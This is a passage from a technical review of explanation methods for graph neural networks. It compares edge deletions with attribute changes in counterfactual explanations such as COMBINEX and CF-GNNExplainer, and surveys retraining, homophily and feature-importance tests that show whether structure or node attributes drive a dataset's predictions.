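| Sinusoidal | $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\pi t/T)\big)$ |
| Dynamic | 0 if $\mathcal{L}_E > \mathcal{L}_X$, otherwise 1 |

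The first three schedules start with almost no penalty on edge changes and end with almost no penalty on attribute changes, so losses from different steps are hard to compare. Near the end, a candidate that changes many attributes and no edges receives almost no penalty, so it can replace an earlier candidate that changed much less. On CiteSeer, the exponential schedule changed 31% of the attributes, while a constant $\alpha$ changed 3%.

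### Results by dataset

Giorgi and colleagues report validity, the share of cases in which the method changed the prediction, and sparsity, the share of edges or attributes it altered (lower is better). They also report fidelity, which by its standard definition scores a case 1 if the GNN was right before the change and wrong after it, −1 if the reverse, and 0 otherwise. When nearly every prediction changes, fidelity mostly depends on the GNN's original accuracy, so it is little help in judging which kind of change is better.

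The table covers node classification with a GCN. The edge-only method is CF-GNNExplainer, and the joint method is COMBINEX with a constant $\alpha$. The second column, for random edge deletion, gives only validity. The other cells give validity, fidelity and the share altered, with the share of attributes before the share of edges for the joint method.

| Dataset | Random edges | Edge-only | Attribute-only | Joint |
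|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.78 / 0.8% | 1.00 / 0.86 / 0.2% | 1.00 / 0.86 / 1.8%, 0.0% |
| CiteSeer | 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.53 / 7.0% | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.1% | 1.00 / 0.76 / 3.1%, 0.0% |
| PubMed | 0.29 | 0.12 / 0.51 / 0.4% | 0.66 / 0.76 / 10.7% | 0.65 / 0.75 / 10.7%, 0.0% |
| Karate | 0.32 | 0.00 / – / – | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.2% | 1.00 / 0.71 / 1.3%, 0.0% |
| Actor | 0.73 | 0.27 / −0.17 / 9.4% | 0.99 / −0.01 / 0.1% | 1.00 / −0.03 / 1.9%, 0.0% |
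| Wisconsin | 0.40 | 0.28 / 0.55 / 18.8% | 1.00 / 0.33 / 0.1% | 1.00 / 0.33 / 0.6%, 0.0% |
| Texas | 0.31 | 0.21 / −0.05 / 15.0% | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.5% | 1.00 / 0.01 / 1.8%, 3.1% |
| Cornell | 0.16 | 0.15 / −0.08 / 33.2% | 1.00 / 0.56 / 0.6% | 1.00 / 0.56 / 2.4%, 8.7% |
| Wiki | 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.73 / 2.3% | 1.00 / 0.80 / 13.7% | 1.00 / 0.80 / 29.7%, 0.2% |
| Facebook | 0.04 | 0.01 / 1.00 / 16.2% | 0.85 / 0.78 / 1.0% | 0.80 / 0.77 / 3.5%, 2.4% |
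| AIDS | 0.32 | 0.12 / 0.11 / 6.2% | 0.92 / 0.77 / 86.0% | 0.96 / 0.76 / 82.2%, 25.2% |
| Enzymes | 0.43 | 0.12 / 0.36 / 2.8% | 0.89 / 0.77 / 68.4% | 0.68 / 0.74 / 59.0%, 6.1% |
| Proteins | 0.20 | 0.00 / – / – | 0.84 / 0.32 / 55.0% | 0.90 / 0.34 / 50.8%, 14.2% |

Attribute changes have much higher validity than edge deletions on all 13 datasets. But CF-GNNExplainer's results underestimate how often deleting edges can change a prediction, because random deletion changed more predictions than CF-GNNExplainer did on every dataset. Giorgi and colleagues ran COMBINEX with attribute changes alone but not with edge changes alone, so the table has no edge-only version of COMBINEX.

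Edge changes come closest to having an outright advantage on Actor, a network of actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages, but they don't have one on any dataset in the table. Randomly deleting 45% of Actor's edges changed 73% of the predictions, while randomly altering 49% of its attributes changed only 23%. The difference was smaller on Cora, at 24% for edges and 13% for attributes, and reversed on CiteSeer, at 12% for edges and 51% for attributes.

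CF-GNNExplainer's validity on CiteSeer is 10.8% here, but Tan and colleagues report a PN of 69.5% for the same method and dataset. A poor search can't fully explain the gap, since random deletion reached only 12.3% in the COMBINEX experiments. Self-loops could also contribute. If Tan and colleagues' GCN had none, or if their deletions could remove them, a paper's own words would no longer keep its prediction from changing.

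### A setting where edges cannot matter

The results were most extreme for ChebNet, a type of GNN. On CiteSeer, the two edge-only methods, CF-GNNExplainer and random edge deletion, both had a validity of 0.000, while all six versions of COMBINEX scored at least 0.998. The edge-only methods also scored 0.000 on the other 12 node-classification datasets.

This looks like decisive evidence for attribute changes, but the model's settings probably guaranteed it. A ChebNet layer computes

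$$H = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} T_k(\tilde{L})\, X\, \Theta_k, \qquad T_0(\tilde{L}) = I$$

where $X$ holds the attributes, $\Theta_k$ holds learned weights, and $\tilde{L}$ is a matrix that describes the edges. Giorgi and colleagues set $K$ to 1. Only the term with $k = 0$ then remains, and $H = X\Theta_0$ doesn't contain the edges at all. They write that a ChebNet with $K = 1$ resembles a GCN, but their own formula contradicts this. The model is an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own attributes, so deleting edges could never change its predictions.

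By the same reasoning, edge-only methods should also score zero with ChebNet in graph classification, but CF-GNNExplainer has a validity of 0.24 on AIDS and 0.60 on Proteins. Either those models used a different $K$ or something other than the edges changed the predictions, so the graph-classification results should be treated with more caution.

### Joint changes against attribute changes alone

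With a GCN, the joint and attribute-only versions both changed every prediction on seven of the 13 datasets. Among the rest, the joint version did better on AIDS and Proteins, worse on Facebook and Enzymes, and about the same on PubMed and Actor. Giorgi and colleagues credit COMBINEX's results to its balance between attribute and edge changes, but the joint version deleted almost no edges on six datasets.

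Choosing the best schedule for each dataset raises joint validity to 0.97 on AIDS, 0.99 on Enzymes and 0.93 on Proteins. These gains don't seem to come from edge deletions either. The exponential schedule, which worked best on Enzymes and Proteins, deleted almost no edges on either. The best schedule on AIDS deleted only 1.8% of edges, far fewer than the constant version, which had lower validity.

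The joint version also often made more changes than necessary. On CiteSeer, it changed roughly 30 times as many attributes as the attribute-only version, with the same validity. These experiments therefore show that changing attributes is effective, but not that also deleting edges improves the results.

### Removing evidence and adding it

COMBINEX can add or remove attributes, but it can only remove edges. For example, it can add the word "neuron" to a paper on genetics, which gives the model evidence for a new class. It also has thousands of attributes to change, so it is unsurprising that it can usually reach another class. High validity therefore doesn't prove that the original prediction depended on attributes.

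CF² treats edges and node attributes more evenly than COMBINEX does, because its masks can only remove them. On CiteSeer, edges and attributes were nearly tied. The contrast with COMBINEX is only suggestive because the models were different, but a fair test should either limit both kinds of change to removal or allow additions for both.

Several methods from 2026 allow edges to be added. *ATEX-CF* (2026) finds influential new edges in node classification using techniques from adversarial attacks, which search for changes that fool a model. It combines these additions with deletions but does not change attributes. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that methods limited to deletion can only point to parts of the existing graph. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) likewise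 argues that a larger graph can be a useful explanation. For example, if a GNN classifies a paper partly based on the absence of a certain citation, only an added edge can show this.

XPlore, the method in *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), allows the widest range of changes, combining edge additions, edge deletions and attribute changes. Researchers could use it to compare these kinds of change directly by switching off one at a time and leaving the rest of the method the same.

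### The price of an edge

Any joint method must set how many attribute changes count as much as one edge change. Suppose that deleting one citation would change a prediction, and so would changing three words. If the penalty is $1-\alpha$ for each edge and $\alpha$ for each word, deleting the citation has the lower total penalty whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.25. At 0.2, the method would select the words instead, so the explanation would switch from structure to attributes even though the GNN is the same.

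CF² counts one edge and one attribute as equal. On CiteSeer, three edges had about the same effect as 63 attributes, so the edge change looks much smaller by this count. The attribute change looks smaller when each is measured as a proportion, because the average CiteSeer paper has only about three edges, while 63 attributes, each representing a word, are under 2% of the vocabulary.

COMBINEX may penalize deleting edges far more than changing attributes. Its edge loss is a sum, but its loss for continuous attributes is an average, and common software also averages the loss for discrete attributes by default. If COMBINEX uses that default, then for 20 CiteSeer papers with 3,703 attributes each, changing one word adds only $\alpha/74{,}060$ to the loss, while deleting an edge adds at least $0.5(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, deleting one edge would add at least as much to the loss as changing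 about 37,000 words. This could explain why the joint version so rarely deletes edges.

Attribute changes that are easy to make can also be unrealistic. COMBINEX keeps each attribute within its permitted range but doesn't check whether the values make sense together. If separate attributes marked an atom as carbon or nitrogen, COMBINEX could turn both on for the same atom. On the AIDS dataset, where each atom has only four attributes, the attribute-only version changed 86% of them.

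Giorgi and colleagues partly address this by measuring how far each counterfactual lies from the dataset's average graph representation, although a small distance doesn't rule out an impossible atom. On CiteSeer the distance was 1.8 for CF-GNNExplainer (counting only the 11% of cases in which it succeeded), 2.5 for attribute-only changes, 5.6 for the joint version with a constant $\alpha$, 27.1 for the joint version with the exponential schedule, and 32.9 for random attribute changes.

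Edge deletions can be unrealistic too, since a published paper can't withdraw a citation. In a social network, however, a user can drop a contact but can't change their age. The right weight for an edge deletion relative to an attribute change therefore depends on the application. Researchers could avoid choosing a weight by reporting the fewest attribute changes that alter each prediction after zero, one or two edge deletions.

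## Measuring whether structure or attributes drive a dataset's predictions

Counterfactual tests show which changes alter the predictions of one trained GNN, but not whether the labels depend on links or on attributes. A GNN may rely on links that carry no useful information.

Researchers can change a dataset's edges or node attributes and train a new model, whose accuracy shows how much useful information the changed data still contain. Running the original model on the changed data instead shows what that model depends on.

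| Change | With a newly trained model | With the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all links | Are attributes enough to predict the labels? | Do the predictions depend on links? |
| Replace or shuffle attributes | Are links enough to predict the labels? | Do the predictions depend on attributes? |
| Rewire links at random | Are the real links better than arbitrary ones? | Does it matter which nodes are linked? |

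Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, organize such changes into a framework called RINGS. It can remove the links, link all nodes to each other, or replace the links with random ones. It can also replace the attributes with zeros, a unique identifier for each node, or random values. They tune and train a model on each version and test whether its accuracy differs from that of a model trained on the original dataset. If removing the links makes no difference, they take this as evidence that the links add no relevant information beyond what the attributes supply. Their experiments cover only graph classification, but the same comparisons work for node classification.

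### Training without the links

Azizpour, Navarro and Segarra (2025), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, made most of these comparisons on eight node-classification datasets. The attribute-only model is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own attributes. Photo and Computers are networks of Amazon products that customers often buy together, and the last three are networks of university web pages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

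| Dataset | GNN | Attribute-only | GNN, shuffled attributes | GNN, noise as attributes | GNN, random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.8 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 82.9 | 37.0 |
| CiteSeer | 74.4 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 67.4 | 35.1 |
| PubMed | 88.9 | 88.7 | 47.4 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| Photo | 94.0 | 88.7 | 66.8 | 89.9 | 30.5 |
| Computers | 90.6 | 81.6 | 51.1 | 85.5 | 37.6 |
| Cornell | 74.6 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 49.2 | 67.6 |
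| Texas | 82.7 | 82.7 | 53.0 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Wisconsin | 82.8 | 83.6 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 78.4 |

(They presumably trained a new model for each column, since a GNN trained on real words could hardly classify 83% of Cora papers from noise.)

The links add about 12 points of accuracy on Cora and 9 on Computers, but almost nothing on PubMed or the web-page networks. The web-page networks are tiny, with 183 nodes in Texas and 251 in Wisconsin, and accuracy on them varies by several points between runs, so the attribute-only model's lead on Cornell could easily be due to chance.

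This comparison is only fair if both models are well tuned. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024) tuned an MLP and raised its accuracy on Computers from a published 44.9% to 82.6%. This matched the published accuracy of a GCN, and they concluded that links add little on five of the seven datasets they studied, including Computers and PubMed. However, they took their GNN results from earlier papers. On Computers, Azizpour and colleagues' MLP reaches a similar 81.6%, but their GNN reaches 90.6%. The conclusion about Computers therefore seems to depend on an old GNN result, while both studies support the one about PubMed.

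*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected results from 885 papers and compared the best method in each paper with the best MLP result in the literature. On Texas, Cornell, Actor and Wisconsin, graph methods gave no benefit over MLPs. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, the best known MLP beat every other method in the paper. The best of many results on a tiny dataset is partly luck, so this figure probably overstates the MLP's advantage. Ritzert also found strong MLP results on PubMed and the Coauthor networks, and advises against measuring progress in graph learning on datasets where the links are unimportant.

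The same pattern appears in graph classification. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* reports that on GossipCop, a benchmark for detecting fake news, an MLP reached 93.9% accuracy and GraphSAGE 95.5%. GossipCop's attributes come from language models and are highly informative. On synthetic data with noisy or random attributes, GNNs outperformed MLPs by up to 20%. How much links improve predictions can therefore depend on how informative the attributes are.

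### Models that cannot ignore their links

On PubMed, adding the real links to the attribute-only model raises accuracy by only 0.2 points, but training on random links lowers the GNN's accuracy by about 22 points. A GCN mixes every node's representation with those of its neighbours, so it can't simply ignore unhelpful links. Its predictions can therefore depend on PubMed's links even though the labels can be predicted almost as well without them, and an explanation that gives those links high scores could be correct about the model.

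The GNN for the web-page networks loses much less with random links, about four points on Wisconsin. It is a topology adaptive GCN (TAGCN), which has separate weights for a node's own attributes and can rely on them when the neighbours are uninformative.

Artificial links can work as well as real ones, or better. *Position* (2025), a paper about weak benchmarks in graph learning, compares the real links in molecular graphs with a fixed, regular pattern of links unrelated to the molecules. The fixed pattern matched or beat the real links in five of nine graph-classification experiments. A GNN may benefit from links because they let information pass between nodes, whichever nodes they connect.

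### Training without the attributes

Different ways of removing attributes test different things. If every node has the same value, a GNN can learn only from the shape of the graph around each node, such as its number of links. If every node has its own random pattern, the GNN can also recognize particular neighbours. It can learn, for example, that papers near a known genetics paper are probably about genetics. This probably helps explain why random patterns work so well on Cora. Constant values would probably do much worse there, because a paper's number of citations is only weakly related to its subject.

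Shuffling gives each node the real attributes of another node. Accuracy was lower with shuffled attributes than with noise on all eight datasets, and on PubMed the difference was 29 points. Shuffled attributes can push a GNN toward the wrong class, since words typical of one class end up on papers in another. Low accuracy after shuffling therefore doesn't prove that the links are uninformative.

On some datasets, a GNN can predict well even when every node has the same attributes. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying MPNNs*, tested a GNN for directed graphs on Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of web pages. Replacing all the attributes with 1 lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 78.1% on Chameleon and from 76.1% to 75.6% on Squirrel. An MLP, which ignores the links, reached only 48.0% and 36.3%. By these tests, the labels in both datasets depend mostly on structure. However, Ritzert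 lists test-data leakage among the known problems of this older group of datasets, and leakage might make the links look more useful than they are.

The same experiment contains a warning. When Jiang and colleagues used a GNN that averages its neighbours' messages, constant attributes reduced accuracy to 23.0% on Chameleon and 19.5% on Squirrel. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a node has $d$ neighbours and each sends the value $c$, the average is

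$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} c = c$$

regardless of $d$, so every node looks the same. Using each node's number of incoming links as its attribute restored accuracy to 77.0% and 73.0%. A standard GCN doesn't have this problem, because its weights don't normally add up to 1. A graph attention network does, so a structure-only test with constant attributes would fail on it even if the links determined every label.

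### How often neighbours share a label

A cheaper measure requires no training. Edge homophily is the share of links that join two nodes with the same label:

$$h = \frac{|\{(i,j) \in E : y_i = y_j\}|}{|E|}$$

Lapenna and De Bacco (2025), in *How Do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network*, give values of 0.81 for Cora, 0.74 for CiteSeer, 0.23 for Chameleon, 0.21 for Wisconsin and 0.11 for Texas.

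High homophily means that neighbours' labels are good evidence about a node's own label, but the node's attributes may be just as good. Papanikou and Pitoura (2026), in *TACENR*, report a homophily of 0.8 for both Cora and PubMed. Yet links add about 12 points of accuracy on Cora and almost nothing on PubMed.

Low homophily also doesn't show whether structure or attributes drive the predictions. Chameleon and Wisconsin have nearly the same homophily, but links alone are enough for 78% accuracy on Chameleon, while Wisconsin's labels depend mainly on attributes. Links between different classes can be informative if they follow a pattern. For example, if every link in a two-class network joins one class to the other, homophily is zero, but a single neighbour's label determines the node's own. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks* finds that ordinary GCNs can do well on some graphs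 with low homophily.

Coupette and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use labels. They calculate the distance between every pair of nodes twice, once from the attributes and once from the links. They scale both sets of distances so that the largest is 1, then average the absolute difference between each pair's two distances. A high result means that links and attributes describe different relationships between nodes. The measure can't show whether either helps to predict the labels.

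### How links change which attributes matter

The tests so far treat the attributes as a single block. Azizpour and colleagues also studied individual attributes, starting with an upper bound on the error in a two-layer GCN's representations. They compare the GCN with an ideal case in which links join only nodes of the same class and all nodes in a class have the same attributes. One part of the bound grows with the links between classes. The other part, slightly simplified, is

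$$\sum_{i,j} \big|w^*_{ij} - w_{ij}\big| \; \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$, or zero if the two aren't linked. The ideal weight $w^*_{ij}$ is $1/p$ if both nodes belong to the same class of $p$ nodes and zero otherwise. The last factor is the distance between the attributes of nodes $i$ and $j$.

Suppose the word "neuron" separates neuroscience papers from genetics papers very well. It increases the distance between papers in different classes, which does no harm if they aren't linked, because both weights are then zero. If they are linked, the larger distance increases the bound, since each paper receives words typical of the other's class. The best word for an attribute-only model can therefore cause errors in a GNN, though the bound only limits the size of these errors and doesn't prove that they occur. *Let Your Features Tell the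 Differences* makes the related argument that combining neighbours' attributes helps with some attributes and harms others.

To find the attributes that matter to a GNN, Azizpour and colleagues shuffle one attribute at a time among all nodes and measure the loss of accuracy on validation data:

$$\delta_m = \text{Acc}(X) - \text{Acc}(\tilde{X}^{(m)})$$

where $\tilde{X}^{(m)}$ is the attribute table after shuffling column $m$. They then keep the attributes with the largest losses and continue training. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing attributes: TFI, a score for GCNs that takes links into account, and mutual information, which measures how well an attribute predicts the labels without using links. Each method kept 5% of the attributes on PubMed and 2% elsewhere, which is about 29 words on Cora.

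| Attributes kept | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.8 | 74.4 | 88.9 | 82.8 |
| Best by shuffling | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.1 | 73.2 |
| Best by TFI | 72.7 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 52.4 |
| Best by mutual information | 66.8 | 63.8 | 86.0 | 69.6 |
| Random choice | 39.8 | 34.4 | 70.7 | 57.0 |

TFI chose better attributes than mutual information on Cora and CiteSeer, where links improve accuracy, but worse ones on PubMed and Wisconsin, where they don't. This fits the theory that links change which attributes are informative. Shuffling did best on all four datasets, presumably because it directly measures each attribute's effect on the GNN.

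Shuffling was less successful when Azizpour and colleagues removed half of the remaining attributes every 50 training steps. With 6.25% of Photo's attributes left, it gave an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 92.0% for TFI. Azizpour and colleagues also caution that shuffling can overestimate the importance of correlated attributes.

Shuffling a word changes it in the explained paper and its neighbours at once, so the score can't separate the effect of the paper's own words from that of its neighbours' words. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026) separate the two in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*. They calculate fixed summaries, such as the average, of the attributes one step away, two steps away and so on, and give these to an MLP along with the node's own attributes. The MLP rivalled or outperformed GNNs on 12 of 14 benchmarks. Each distance has its own inputs, so standard methods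 can measure the importance of each distance separately.

Calling Minesweeper, one of the two exceptions, either structure-driven or attribute-driven would be misleading. Each node is a square in the game, and the task is to predict which squares contain bombs. The most important input was the share of neighbours that have no bombs next to them. A square with even one such neighbour must be safe. This evidence is an attribute of the neighbours, but the links determine which nodes' attributes count.

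### TACENR

Papanikou and Pitoura developed TACENR to explain why a node has a particular representation, not why a GNN puts it in a particular class. They applied it to GCNs, GATs and GraphSAGE, and to two methods, node2vec and role2vec, that learn representations from links alone. For each node, TACENR works as follows:

1. It finds the nodes with the most similar representations and those with the least similar ones.
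2. It describes nodes by their attributes, by structural properties such as the number of links and triangles, and by measures of how close they are to other nodes in the graph.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts the similarity of two nodes' representations from these descriptions.
4. It uses the coefficients as importance scores.

Papanikou and Pitoura averaged the scores over a random 10% of nodes in each dataset and looked at the ten highest. The results for GNNs varied more between datasets than between types of GNN:

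| Dataset | Most important properties | Papanikou and Pitoura's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | Both structure and attributes | Linked papers tend to share a label, and neighbours are often linked to each other |
| CiteSeer | Structure ahead of attributes | 99% of attribute values are zero, and the few tightly connected neighbourhoods stand out |
| PubMed | Both structure and attributes | Linked papers tend to share a label, and fewer attribute values are zero |
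| PPI, a network of proteins | Mostly attributes | Nodes have about 31 links on average, so dense neighbourhoods are common and distinguish them less |

TACENR compares individual properties, which may explain why its CiteSeer result seems to conflict with the accuracy figures. An attribute-only model reaches 70% on CiteSeer, only about four points below the GNN. Every paper has a link count, but most words occur in very few papers, so a single word can rarely account for much of the similarity between representations. Thousands of words could together matter more than any structural property, even if each word has a low score.

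The ranking also depends on which properties TACENR includes. When Papanikou and Pitoura added the shortest distance between two nodes, it became one of the most important properties on Cora for every method. These properties summarize the graph around a node, so a high score for the number of links doesn't show which edges are important.

One version of TACENR gives more weight to the parts of a representation that affect the predicted class. When Papanikou and Pitoura compared this version with GNNExplainer and other methods, they gave it only attributes, so the comparison can't show whether structure or attributes matter more to the predictions.

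### Differences between nodes

An average over a dataset can hide opposite results for different nodes. In a GCN, a node's own attributes have a weight of $1/d$ in each layer, where $d$ is its number of links plus one for its self-loop. The weight is 1 for an isolated node and 1/10 for a node with nine links. Predictions for isolated nodes therefore depend only on their own attributes, even if structure drives the predictions for the rest of the dataset.

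A dataset's average can hide differences between nodes. If half the nodes in a graph are isolated, and deleting every link changes 60% of the predictions for the well-connected other half, the average is 30%, which describes neither group. Accuracy can also hide differences. The GNN's lead of about 12 points on Cora could mean that using links corrected 12% of predictions and spoiled none, or that it corrected 20% and spoiled 8%.

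For example, in TACENR's results on BA-Shapes, the synthetic graph with planted houses, local properties such as the number of links and triangles were most important for nodes in houses. For the other nodes, a measure of their place in the whole graph was most important. Azizpour and colleagues' bound suggests that nodes with many links in large classes are easier to predict. Researchers should therefore report results separately for nodes with few and many links.

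### A procedure for one trained model

Suppose that a researcher wants to explain a two-layer GCN's predictions for 200 papers in a citation network. The following steps would show which scores to report:

1. Train a well-tuned MLP on the same training papers, as *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (2024) recommends doing before using any graph method. Then train new GCNs with noise and with constant values as attributes. These models show what the labels depend on.
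2. Return to the original GCN and delete all links except self-loops, without retraining. Record which predictions change. Then restore the links and shuffle the neighbours' attributes several times, leaving the explained paper's own attributes in place. If deleting links changes many predictions but shuffling changes few, the shape of the graph probably matters more than the neighbours' words.
3. Learn an edge mask alone, an attribute mask alone with one number per node, and both masks together. Use them to compute edge-only, attribute-only and combined rankings. The edge-only ranking should not come from the joint masks, because joint learning can divide the importance of a message arbitrarily between the two.
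4. Keep the explained paper and the top three other papers from each ranking, and run the GCN again. Include a random ranking for comparison. Repeat the test by deleting the top three papers instead.

In this invented example, 146 of the 200 predictions stay the same after the researcher deletes every link. We assume that these 146 also stay the same under every ranking. The table shows how many predictions each ranking preserves in the test that keeps three papers.

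| Ranking | Predictions that need neighbours (54) | All predictions (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 171 (85.5%) |
| Attribute-only | 33 | 179 (89.5%) |
| Edge-only | 40 | 186 (93.0%) |
| Combined | 43 | 189 (94.5%) |

Even the random ranking looks good over all 200 papers. Among the 54 that need their neighbours, the combined ranking preserves three more predictions than the edge-only ranking. Suppose the two rankings differ on nine papers, with the combined ranking succeeding on six and the edge-only ranking on three. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time, so the researcher has no good reason to add attribute scores to the edge scores when ranking neighbours for these 54 papers. For the other 146, the paper's own attributes are enough to preserve the prediction, so the attribute scores are the ones to report.

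If the split were eight to one, a result that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The researcher should then recompute the combined ranking with shuffled attribute scores, the control proposed earlier for Cora. If the advantage disappears, both scores are worth reporting for the 54 papers.
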